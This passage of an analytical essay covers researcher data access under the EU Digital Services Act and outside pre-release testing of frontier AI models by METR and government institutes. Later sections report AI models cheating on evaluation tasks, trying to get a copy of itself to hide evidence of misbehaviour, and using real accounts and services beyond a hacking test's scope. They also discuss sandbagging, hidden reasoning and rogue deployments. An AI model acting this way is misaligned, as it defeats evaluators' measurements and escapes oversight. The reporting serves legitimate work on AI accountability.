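The Commission set out the procedure for accessing non-public data in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements a law. Researchers have been able to apply for access since the act took effect on 29 October 2025.

Suppose a political scientist at a German university wants to know whether temporary changes to Facebook's feed before an election reduced the spread of false claims. She needs Facebook's log of the changes, the results of its internal tests and records of what users saw. Facebook's main EU office is in Ireland, so Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on her request. The table shows the steps her request would take under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) and Article 40.

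| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| She applies through the Commission's online portal | None | She chooses which data to ask for and can suggest how to receive them |
| The coordinator vets her and sends Facebook a "reasoned request", or turns her down | 80 working days, or longer if the coordinator gives reasons | The Irish coordinator; if she applied through the German one, its assessment is only advisory |
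| Facebook asks for an amendment | 15 days after it receives the request | Facebook decides whether to ask, but only two grounds count |
| The coordinator rules on the amendment | 15 days | The Irish coordinator |
| Facebook asks for mediation | 5 working days after the ruling | The Irish coordinator can decline to take part |
| Mediation | It must start within 20 working days and last at most 40 | Facebook and the coordinator have to agree; otherwise the ruling stands |
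| Facebook gives her access | The date in the reasoned request | The Irish coordinator sets the start, the end and the conditions |

If every step before access takes the full time allowed, the process lasts nearly eight months, and longer if the coordinator extends the vetting. A researcher must also apply separately for each platform, so comparing Facebook with TikTok requires two applications.

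Facebook can seek an amendment on the ground that it does not have access to the data. The coordinator must then check whether Facebook has supported this claim, for example by showing that the data never existed or that encryption prevents access, and whether the problem is temporary. The other ground is that access would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In that case the coordinator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it.

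In either case, Facebook must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. This gives the company some influence over what she studies. If it offers weekly totals instead of individual records, the coordinator must judge whether the totals can answer her question, and may consult independent experts before ruling.

Facebook pays for any mediation. The coordinator may invite the researcher to take part, but the researcher has no right to do so. Facebook can also go to court at any stage. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing by an Irish law firm, points out that a platform that opposes giving a researcher any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request, because Irish law sets tight time limits.

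### File transfer or a secure environment

The coordinator also decides how the researcher receives the data. Facebook may have to send her files or let her download the data through an interface. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where she can analyse the data but not take them away. The term is broader than "secure enclave", and such an environment does not need special hardware.

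Either the platform or a third party can run the environment. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, limit access to the requested data, provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs of who did what. If Facebook runs the environment for a study of Facebook, it holds a record of the researcher's work. The delegated act allows this, but the coordinator could choose an environment run by someone else.

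Facebook may not add its own conditions, such as a deadline for deleting the data or a ban on standard analysis software, if they would hinder the research and are not in the reasoned request. Only the coordinator, not Facebook, can end the researcher's access early. To do so, it must find that she no longer meets the conditions for access, and it must hear her side first. The researchers who studied pymetrics' records had no such protection.

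### Asking for data that only the platform knows about

A researcher can't easily request a dataset she has never heard of, and the company's staff may not tell her that it exists, which is what Michael Wagner heard about Meta. The delegated act addresses this mainly by requiring every designated platform to publish a data catalogue and update it regularly. The catalogue must describe the data that researchers can request, how those data are structured, and the platform's suggested method of access. It should include, in particular, data on the systemic risks that the platform identified in its annual risk assessment and on its measures against them. The platform may reuse documents that it wrote for advertisers or app developers.

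The Commission acknowledges that the catalogues don't have to be complete. A platform may leave out details that would endanger privacy, security or confidentiality. The platform also writes the risk assessment on which the catalogue draws, so a risk it has overlooked or played down is less likely to appear in either. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and "highly superficial so far" in a lecture. GESIS was then about to launch a website to monitor them.

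Because the catalogues are incomplete, the rules let researchers ask for data that no catalogue lists. An application has to describe the data's format and scope, but specific attributes only "where possible", so the political scientist can ask for "the log of changes to the feed's ranking" without knowing what Facebook calls it. The delegated act also lists examples of what researchers can request:

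- users' profiles, networks of contacts, and histories of what each person saw and did
- the data behind personalised recommendations
- data on how advertisers target people, and on advertising prices
- results of tests on new features before launch, including A/B tests, which show different versions to different users
- records of content moderation, including logs of changes to the systems

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute has mapped the kinds of data that platforms hold internally, which can give researchers further ideas for what to request. Coordinators must publish a summary of every reasoned request, so later applicants will be able to see from each successful request what data exists.

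These methods help a researcher guess what data a platform has, but she can't use them to confirm that she received all of it. Facebook must supply documentation such as codebooks, and must notify the coordinator within three working days of giving access. The delegated act does not require anyone to check that the data are complete. A coordinator could probably use its own powers under Article 40 to investigate, since sharing data with researchers is one of the duties it monitors. But it would first need a reason to suspect that data were missing.

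Outsiders found the gaps in Meta's data by comparing datasets. The Act makes some of these comparisons easier and others harder. Vetted researchers may combine the platform's data with data from elsewhere, as Fabio Giglietto did when he noticed that half of Facebook's US users were missing. But they may use the data only for the approved project, and Coimisiún na Meán's guide says they can't share it with other researchers or even with their paper's reviewers. They would need a new application to reuse the data for a different question, as Bagchi and colleagues did with Meta's older dataset.

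### What researchers have received

Between March and May 2025, before the procedure opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers about their plans and their experience with the platforms' existing access programmes (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). Platforms now use many of these programmes to meet the duty on public data. Of the 27 researchers who had used one, 2 received all the data they asked for, 16 received part and 9 received nothing.

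Most of the respondents wanted to try the new route, and 103 of them expected to submit a total of 602 applications within a year of its opening, including 448 in the first six months. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so they were probably keener to use the route than researchers in general.

By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, about a ninth of what the survey's respondents alone had expected to submit in six months. The Commission gave this figure in its account of a meeting between regulators and platforms that day, held to prepare for the first data requests (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). Coordinators were still assessing the applications, most of which sought data from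 social media platforms on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

In her lecture, which Bruns posted on 16 September 2026, Weller said that coordinators had not yet approved any application for non-public data. Nobody had therefore received such data through Article 40(4), almost eleven months after it became usable. The 80-working-day deadline had passed about a week earlier even for an application that arrived on 19 May, so coordinators must have extended the deadline, rejected applications or returned them as incomplete. Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator rejected one application. According to Weller, coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval.

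Platforms therefore can't have caused the delay by refusing to comply, because they have nothing to refuse until a coordinator sends them a request. Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of the survey, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. Coordinators may also be starting slowly on purpose. The first requests are likely to end up in court, and a coordinator that approved a weak application could lose a case that later researchers would depend on.

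### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has acted on researcher access several times, always over public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act (European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025)). The fine covered X's failure to give researchers the required access, its paid blue checkmark, which misled users about who was verified, and its poor archive of advertisements.

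The Commission objected to X's application process, which hindered researchers, and to its terms of service, which banned them from collecting public data themselves. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, notes that the ban included scraping. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California for breaking X's terms by scraping, but in the EU the Commission treated such a ban as a breach of the law.

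X had 90 working days to address the problems over researchers and advertisements, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported. X therefore has until January 2027, two and a half years after the Commission first told it, in July 2024, that it appeared to be breaking this rule.

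AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, made binding commitments in June 2025 that included access to public data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission reached preliminary findings in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access to public data. Preliminary findings are formal accusations, which a company can answer before the Commission decides. The Commission's May 2026 list of results on researcher access included only the AliExpress commitments and the X decision.

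A researcher whose application for public data fails can complain to the Commission or a coordinator, but the Commission looks for signs that a platform is failing researchers in general and does not rule on individual cases. Complaining to it is therefore of little use to someone studying an election that is weeks away.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, therefore sued X in Germany for access to public data about the federal election of February 2025. Shortly before the vote, a Berlin court ordered X to provide access. In May, after X objected, the court decided that the case had not been urgent enough for an emergency order, although it accepted that German courts could hear such claims. It is uncertain whether researchers elsewhere in the EU can rely on this ruling. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's summary updated in October, says that EU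 case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act in court themselves.

### Objections and replies

While the rules were being written, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. The safeguards address this concern. A researcher must show that she needs the data and can protect them, and the coordinator can consult privacy authorities and insist on a secure environment. Weller replied to the platforms that they regularly sell data, but this is a weaker answer because it doesn't cover the most intrusive requests. In the Irish survey, 34% of researchers expected to ask for data that directly identify people.

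The delegated act also weakens the argument from European privacy law that helped delay Social Science One. Once a coordinator issues a reasoned request, the platform is legally required to share the data, and privacy law accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing personal data. Researchers still need their own legal basis and have to assess the privacy risks.

Trade secrets may be harder to deal with, because almost any internal document about a ranking algorithm could contain one. The data most useful to the political scientist, the log of changes and the test results, are also the most commercially sensitive. The Commission says commercial concerns may change how a researcher gets access but are not an automatic reason to refuse it. That position will matter only if coordinators and courts adopt it, and by mid-September no coordinator had sent a platform a request.

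Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and its meaning is also disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made, anonymous statistics, which suits some quantitative research but not research on documents or individual cases. The Commission's own list of examples includes logs and individual histories, which supports a wider reading.

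The Act covers a long list of systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Critics who find its purpose too narrow have a stronger case about the kind of question it excludes than about the risks it lists. The political scientist's study of false claims before an election clearly qualifies, but a study of how friendships form online might not, however valuable it was. Researchers can request non-EU data only if they explain why they need it to understand a risk inside the EU. Journalists can't become vetted researchers unless they belong to a research organisation.

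For many researchers, the main obstacle is cost. In the Irish survey, 58% named funding as a barrier, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 20% said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. 39% had access to their own secure processing environment. A doctoral student who joins a team after it has applied needs a new application. Coordinators are writing guidance and GESIS now advises applicants, which should help with the paperwork but won't pay for staff or secure computers. Under the Act, researchers must cover those costs themselves, whereas Meta paid for the 2020 election studies.

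Fear is also a barrier to research on platforms, with 43% of respondents in the same survey concerned about legal, personal or safety repercussions. Political pressure from the United States has since given them more reason to worry. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine on X an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later in December 2025, the US government imposed visa bans on five people it accused of promoting censorship, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

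The campaign group EDRi welcomed the fine as proof that the EU would enforce the law despite such pressure (EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025)). The complaint that the Act singles out American firms is weak, since by Peers's count nearly half of the companies designated by February 2026 were not American. The censorship charge is even weaker against Article 40, which gives researchers access to data but no power to remove posts.

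### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT, among other services, in August 2026. The Act has no category for AI chatbots, so the Commission classed it as a search engine, which Weller found odd. The duties apply four months after designation, so OpenAI's begin in December 2026.

Vetted researchers will then be able to apply for OpenAI's non-public data on systemic risks, such as records of how ChatGPT answered questions about an election, or results of its tests of a new feature. They can ask for records of pre-launch tests, but Article 40 gives them no right to test an unreleased model themselves. The EU regulates the most capable models separately, under its AI Act.

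## Testing frontier models before release

Anyone who wants to test a frontier model before its release needs the developer's permission. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has tested models on these terms since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of them written in partnership with developers. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies let it use their models for free.

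### From informal pilots to regular tests

METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, when it tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. METR later asked people not to call these tests audits. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs, and METR could not retrain any of them. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and retraining by the testers.

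METR received much more in later tests. The table is based on METR's reports about each model, except for GPT-5's testing time, which comes from a list by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Time | Version and safeguards | Chain of thought | Information from the developer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Unclear | Several early versions, not the final one | Not applicable | Unclear | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
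| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release; safeguards unclear | Visible | Answers to an "assurance checklist" | OpenAI reviewed the report; METR redacted parts |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, the second one final; safeguards unclear | Visible | Checklist answers and benchmark scores | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
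| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Unclear | Final checkpoint, plus a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards | Raw | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 10 business days each | Pre-release access; safeguards unclear | Visible for Mythos 5.1 | For Mythos 5.1, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text |

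Testing time has not grown steadily. According to miclchen's list, METR had 6 days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 days to test an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The three weeks for GPT-5 are apparently the longest window on record for a recent model, but they amount to about 15 business days, compared with the 20 in the EU's code of practice. The list is a rough guide, because an AI model compiled it, miclchen only spot-checked it, and it leaves out tests whose length is not public.

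Evaluators can also lose part of their testing time. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

An evaluator with too little time can decline to assess a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

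### The assurance checklist

Only the developer knows some of the facts that affect a test result. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about such facts. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR redacted the checklist's exact wording from the GPT-5 report, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. In a comment about the report on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

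METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. It had not verified the answers and assumed they were true. The right-hand column below shows why each answer matters.

| OpenAI's assurance | Consequence if it were false |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities | Test scores would understate what the model can do |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought | A harmless-looking chain of thought would be weak evidence of harmless intentions |
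| The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training | METR's six-month forecast, which extends past trends, could miss a jump |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results | OpenAI's staff could be getting far more out of the model than METR did |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and humans oversaw any security-critical work it did | The model could have chances for sabotage that METR had not considered |

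METR could check some of this indirectly. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found none. Even if the transcripts were a random sample and the reviewers missed nothing, that result is consistent with a rate of nearly 4%, by the rule of three. In an earlier test, METR's automated monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples. The check also relies on another of OpenAI's assurances, because a model that had learned to keep plans to underperform out of its chain of thought would produce clean transcripts too.

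The assurance about contradictory evidence is also weak, because a company that has not looked for such evidence can truthfully say that it knows of none. Still, a specific written assurance is better than none, since a former employee or a later investigation could show that it was false.

An outsider with access to training records could test the assurance about training. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September 2026. They include checking whether its training methods reward a model for deception or for getting around restrictions.

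### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, most of which human contractors have also completed, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A curve through those two points gives it roughly a 30% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

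The curve depends on what counts as success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, passes four by cheating, and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 67% if the evaluator discards them, and 80% if they count as successes. On these tasks alone, the model's 50% horizon is below 16 hours by the first method and above it by the other two.

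For GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences were much larger:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the upper limit of the interval rose to more than five working years. Counting them as successes produced an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

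Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden answer is also a skill, and a worrying one. The choice had made little difference seven months earlier, when METR found cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes raised the model's time horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

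METR could discover cheating of this kind because it ran the tasks itself and could inspect what the model did and submitted, which requires only black-box access. If OpenAI had run the tasks and reported only which ones the model passed, METR might have published a horizon of over 270 hours. The raw chain of thought can add evidence of intent, and in the GPT-5 tests an AI program that read the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR does not report how many of the GPT-5.6 Sol cases each kind of access revealed.

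METR's main conclusion was nevertheless that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

Tests of Anthropic's models show the same dependence. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR also had little background information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on existing trends, supplemented by its own tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities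 are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. As METR's tasks become too easy, evaluations depend more on developers' own figures, so any selective reporting would affect them more.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found these reports reassuring, reasoning that a company that detects overt misbehaviour would probably detect systematic power-seeking too. This inference is open to doubt because, as with a keyword search of incident logs, finding the obvious cases is weak evidence that the less obvious ones would be found. METR partly accepts this objection. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test before release cannot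 determine whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR had begun company-wide assessments earlier that year.

### Who approves the report

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol says that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us" from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

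METR gives several reasons for accepting these terms. Developers can share technical details more freely if they know the details will stay confidential, and they can reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result of the review. It can still publish any part of the work that depends only on information that is now public. It also thinks evaluators can learn how to do this work sooner without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

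These are good reasons for a confidentiality review, but they don't explain why OpenAI needs the power to block conclusions. Meta's agreement with the academics who studied the 2020 election let Meta remove confidential information but not block a result. And an informal understanding protects METR only as long as OpenAI chooses to honour it.

OpenAI describes its review more broadly than METR does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews and approves publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The contract excerpts it published let testers use their results for non-commercial research if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. The excerpts define confidential information to include the outputs of any model or model version that is not public at the time of publication. As worded, this covers early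 checkpoints that are never released, so a tester who found a dangerous behaviour in one would need OpenAI's permission to describe it even after the final model was released. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Its September 2026 principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. If testers can refuse these requests, developers have less control than they would with a right of approval.

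METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the text on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's terms allowed the company to review and change that draft, and METR signed off on the version that appeared in Anthropic's own report on the model. METR therefore stands behind the final wording, but readers cannot tell what Anthropic changed.

The company can also use the result in ways the evaluator did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR had tested for related abilities but noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader of Anthropic's summary could easily assume that METR's work was meant to verify compliance.

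### The UK and US government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, are government bodies that also test models before release. Their testing, too, began by agreement with developers. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading companies accepted the idea of government testing. In August 2024, the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

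The UK institute and the US centre have not gained more testing time by being government bodies. By miclchen's count, the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while the US centre had about a week with each. METR has had longer with several models.

The clearest advantage, at least for the UK institute, is continuing access. In May 2025 it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, to find weaknesses. OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. Continuing access lets a tester check whether a repair worked, which a private evaluator with two weeks before a launch usually can't do. The US centre has also worked with OpenAI, on the security of AI agents. The models that private evaluators get may not differ much from those the government bodies get,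 because OpenAI has also given versions without safeguards to private testers in biology and cybersecurity, and has let several organisations read the chain of thought.

The public often learns about the two bodies' testing from the developer. The testing times for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, come from Anthropic's reports on those models. The UK institute can publish independently in at least some circumstances. On 3 August 2026 it told OpenAI about misbehaviour during one of its tests, and it had published its own account by the time OpenAI responded the next day. But that account concerned an accident in the institute's own test, so it is weak evidence that either body could publish an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model over the developer's objection.

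### Security risks created by testers

That accident supports the developers' case against wider access. According to OpenAI (2026), the test began on 25 July 2026 and asked AI agents to break into three connected simulated networks. The institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and had given the agents live internet access to download tools. It had not told them which uses of the internet were allowed.

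The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and the other 17 involved another company's models. Among other things, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed, opened accounts with outside providers, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system queried it. The institute considered these actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated networks and the task did not require them. Its security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later.

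Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, had a similar accident. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access anyway. The fictional target of one exercise had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the website.

Testers can also be targets of theft. In March 2026 an attacker stole a METR access key for public models from a researcher's personal cloud server, which a software fault had left open to the internet. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use models heavily and produce many errors, and because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

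In May, a group that may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could reveal unpublished data, including some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been in the database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached private data.

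METR's separation of its data partly addresses this concern. It keeps unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and company secrets behind stricter barriers than public models, and the stolen key gave access to none of them. The May incident is less reassuring because an ordinary filing mistake had put sensitive outputs outside those barriers. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual use.

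Another reply is that the July accidents concern only one kind of test, in which models run without safeguards and with a live internet connection. Such tests need strict isolation and constant monitoring, whoever runs them. Keeping them inside the developer would not have removed the risk, since OpenAI's own systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Interviewing staff or checking OpenAI's assurances about training cannot cause such an accident, but either can expose trade secrets. METR itself ranks information about training and internal incidents as more sensitive than access to an unreleased model.

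In August, OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing but gave no finished rules. The company said it would examine how it agrees on a test's scope, how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and provides for them to work in a secure environment on site. Working there should make leaks less likely, but it should also make the assessors more dependent on the company's staff and systems.

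In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that OpenAI's new safety programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list.

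OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The list of approved employees could limit attempts to verify the assurances METR had to take on trust, because an employee who knows that an assurance is wrong may not be on the list.

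## METR's assessments of risk inside AI companies

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before release can come too late, because the company's own staff and AI agents may already be using it. The paper discussed unauthorised internal use and misaligned agents. Some models never reach the public. In July 2026, only Anthropic used its most capable model, which was slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5.

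By late 2025, risk assessment was one of METR's three main lines of work (METR, 2025). The following year it began assessing whole companies, planning to repeat the assessments periodically. This takes much more evidence than testing one model. Suppose two companies use the same model. At the first, it writes code that an engineer reads before anyone runs it. At the second, thousands of copies work as agents and can edit the software that monitors them. Tests of the model would give the same result at both companies, although the second is in far more danger. To see the difference, an evaluator has to know what the agents are allowed to do, how people monitor them and what has already gone wrong.

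### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its first exercise of this kind, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and its pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report covering all four.

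In that report, METR assessed whether internal agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that within months, agents could plausibly start substantially more robust ones.

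METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. In the risk report, however, METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and sets out the terms that limited it.

### Leaving silently

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than it had in its tests of single models, where it had sometimes needed a company's approval to publish.

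Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. The private reports came first, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

Such an option can bias the published results. In an invented example, METR assesses 20 companies and finds serious weaknesses at ten of them. Six of those ten leave, and so does one of the other ten. METR publishes its findings on the remaining 13, of which four have serious weaknesses, so readers see a share of 31% when the real share is 50%. If p is the real share, a is the proportion of weak companies that leave and b is the proportion of the others that leave, then

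published share = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The bias disappears if both kinds of company leave equally often. Readers could also work out how large it might be if they knew how many companies had left. In the example, knowing that seven had left would let them place the real share between 4/20 and 11/20, or 20% and 55%. But there are so few frontier developers that even the count might reveal which ones had left.

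METR had evidence from each of the four named companies, so this bias doesn't affect the pilot's conclusion about them. It is a problem when applying that conclusion to the rest of the industry. The list of participants doesn't show whether another developer refused, withdrew or was never invited.

METR says it allowed the silent exit because it needed strong working relationships with the companies, which were also trying a process with no established template. A company might well have stayed away if withdrawing later would look like an admission of guilt. Ending the silent exit could therefore lead companies to opt out before the assessment instead of during it, and METR has no findings about a company that never joins. Still, outsiders can see that a major developer is missing from a list and ask it why, which they can't do about a withdrawal they never heard of. The silent exit is easier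 to justify for a first attempt than for an assessment that METR wants the whole industry to adopt.

### What the pilot report left out

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR puts a "redaction summary statement" at the top of its risk reports to tell readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. In the pilot's statement, METR says that no company redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR decided what counted as important, and acknowledges that this was subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the full evidence was.

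METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Most careful writers would do the same, but METR mentions these omissions while explaining how its need for good relationships affected its work, so it may have held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In this respect, its report resembles the pooled hiring audits in New York, where an applicant could not tell how her prospective employer had done. A company with unusually weak monitoring would lose little by appearing in such a report.

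One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was a fair description of the pilot, but it became less true in September 2026, when Dario Amodei publicly called for evaluators inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. After that, losing METR would have embarrassed Anthropic.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

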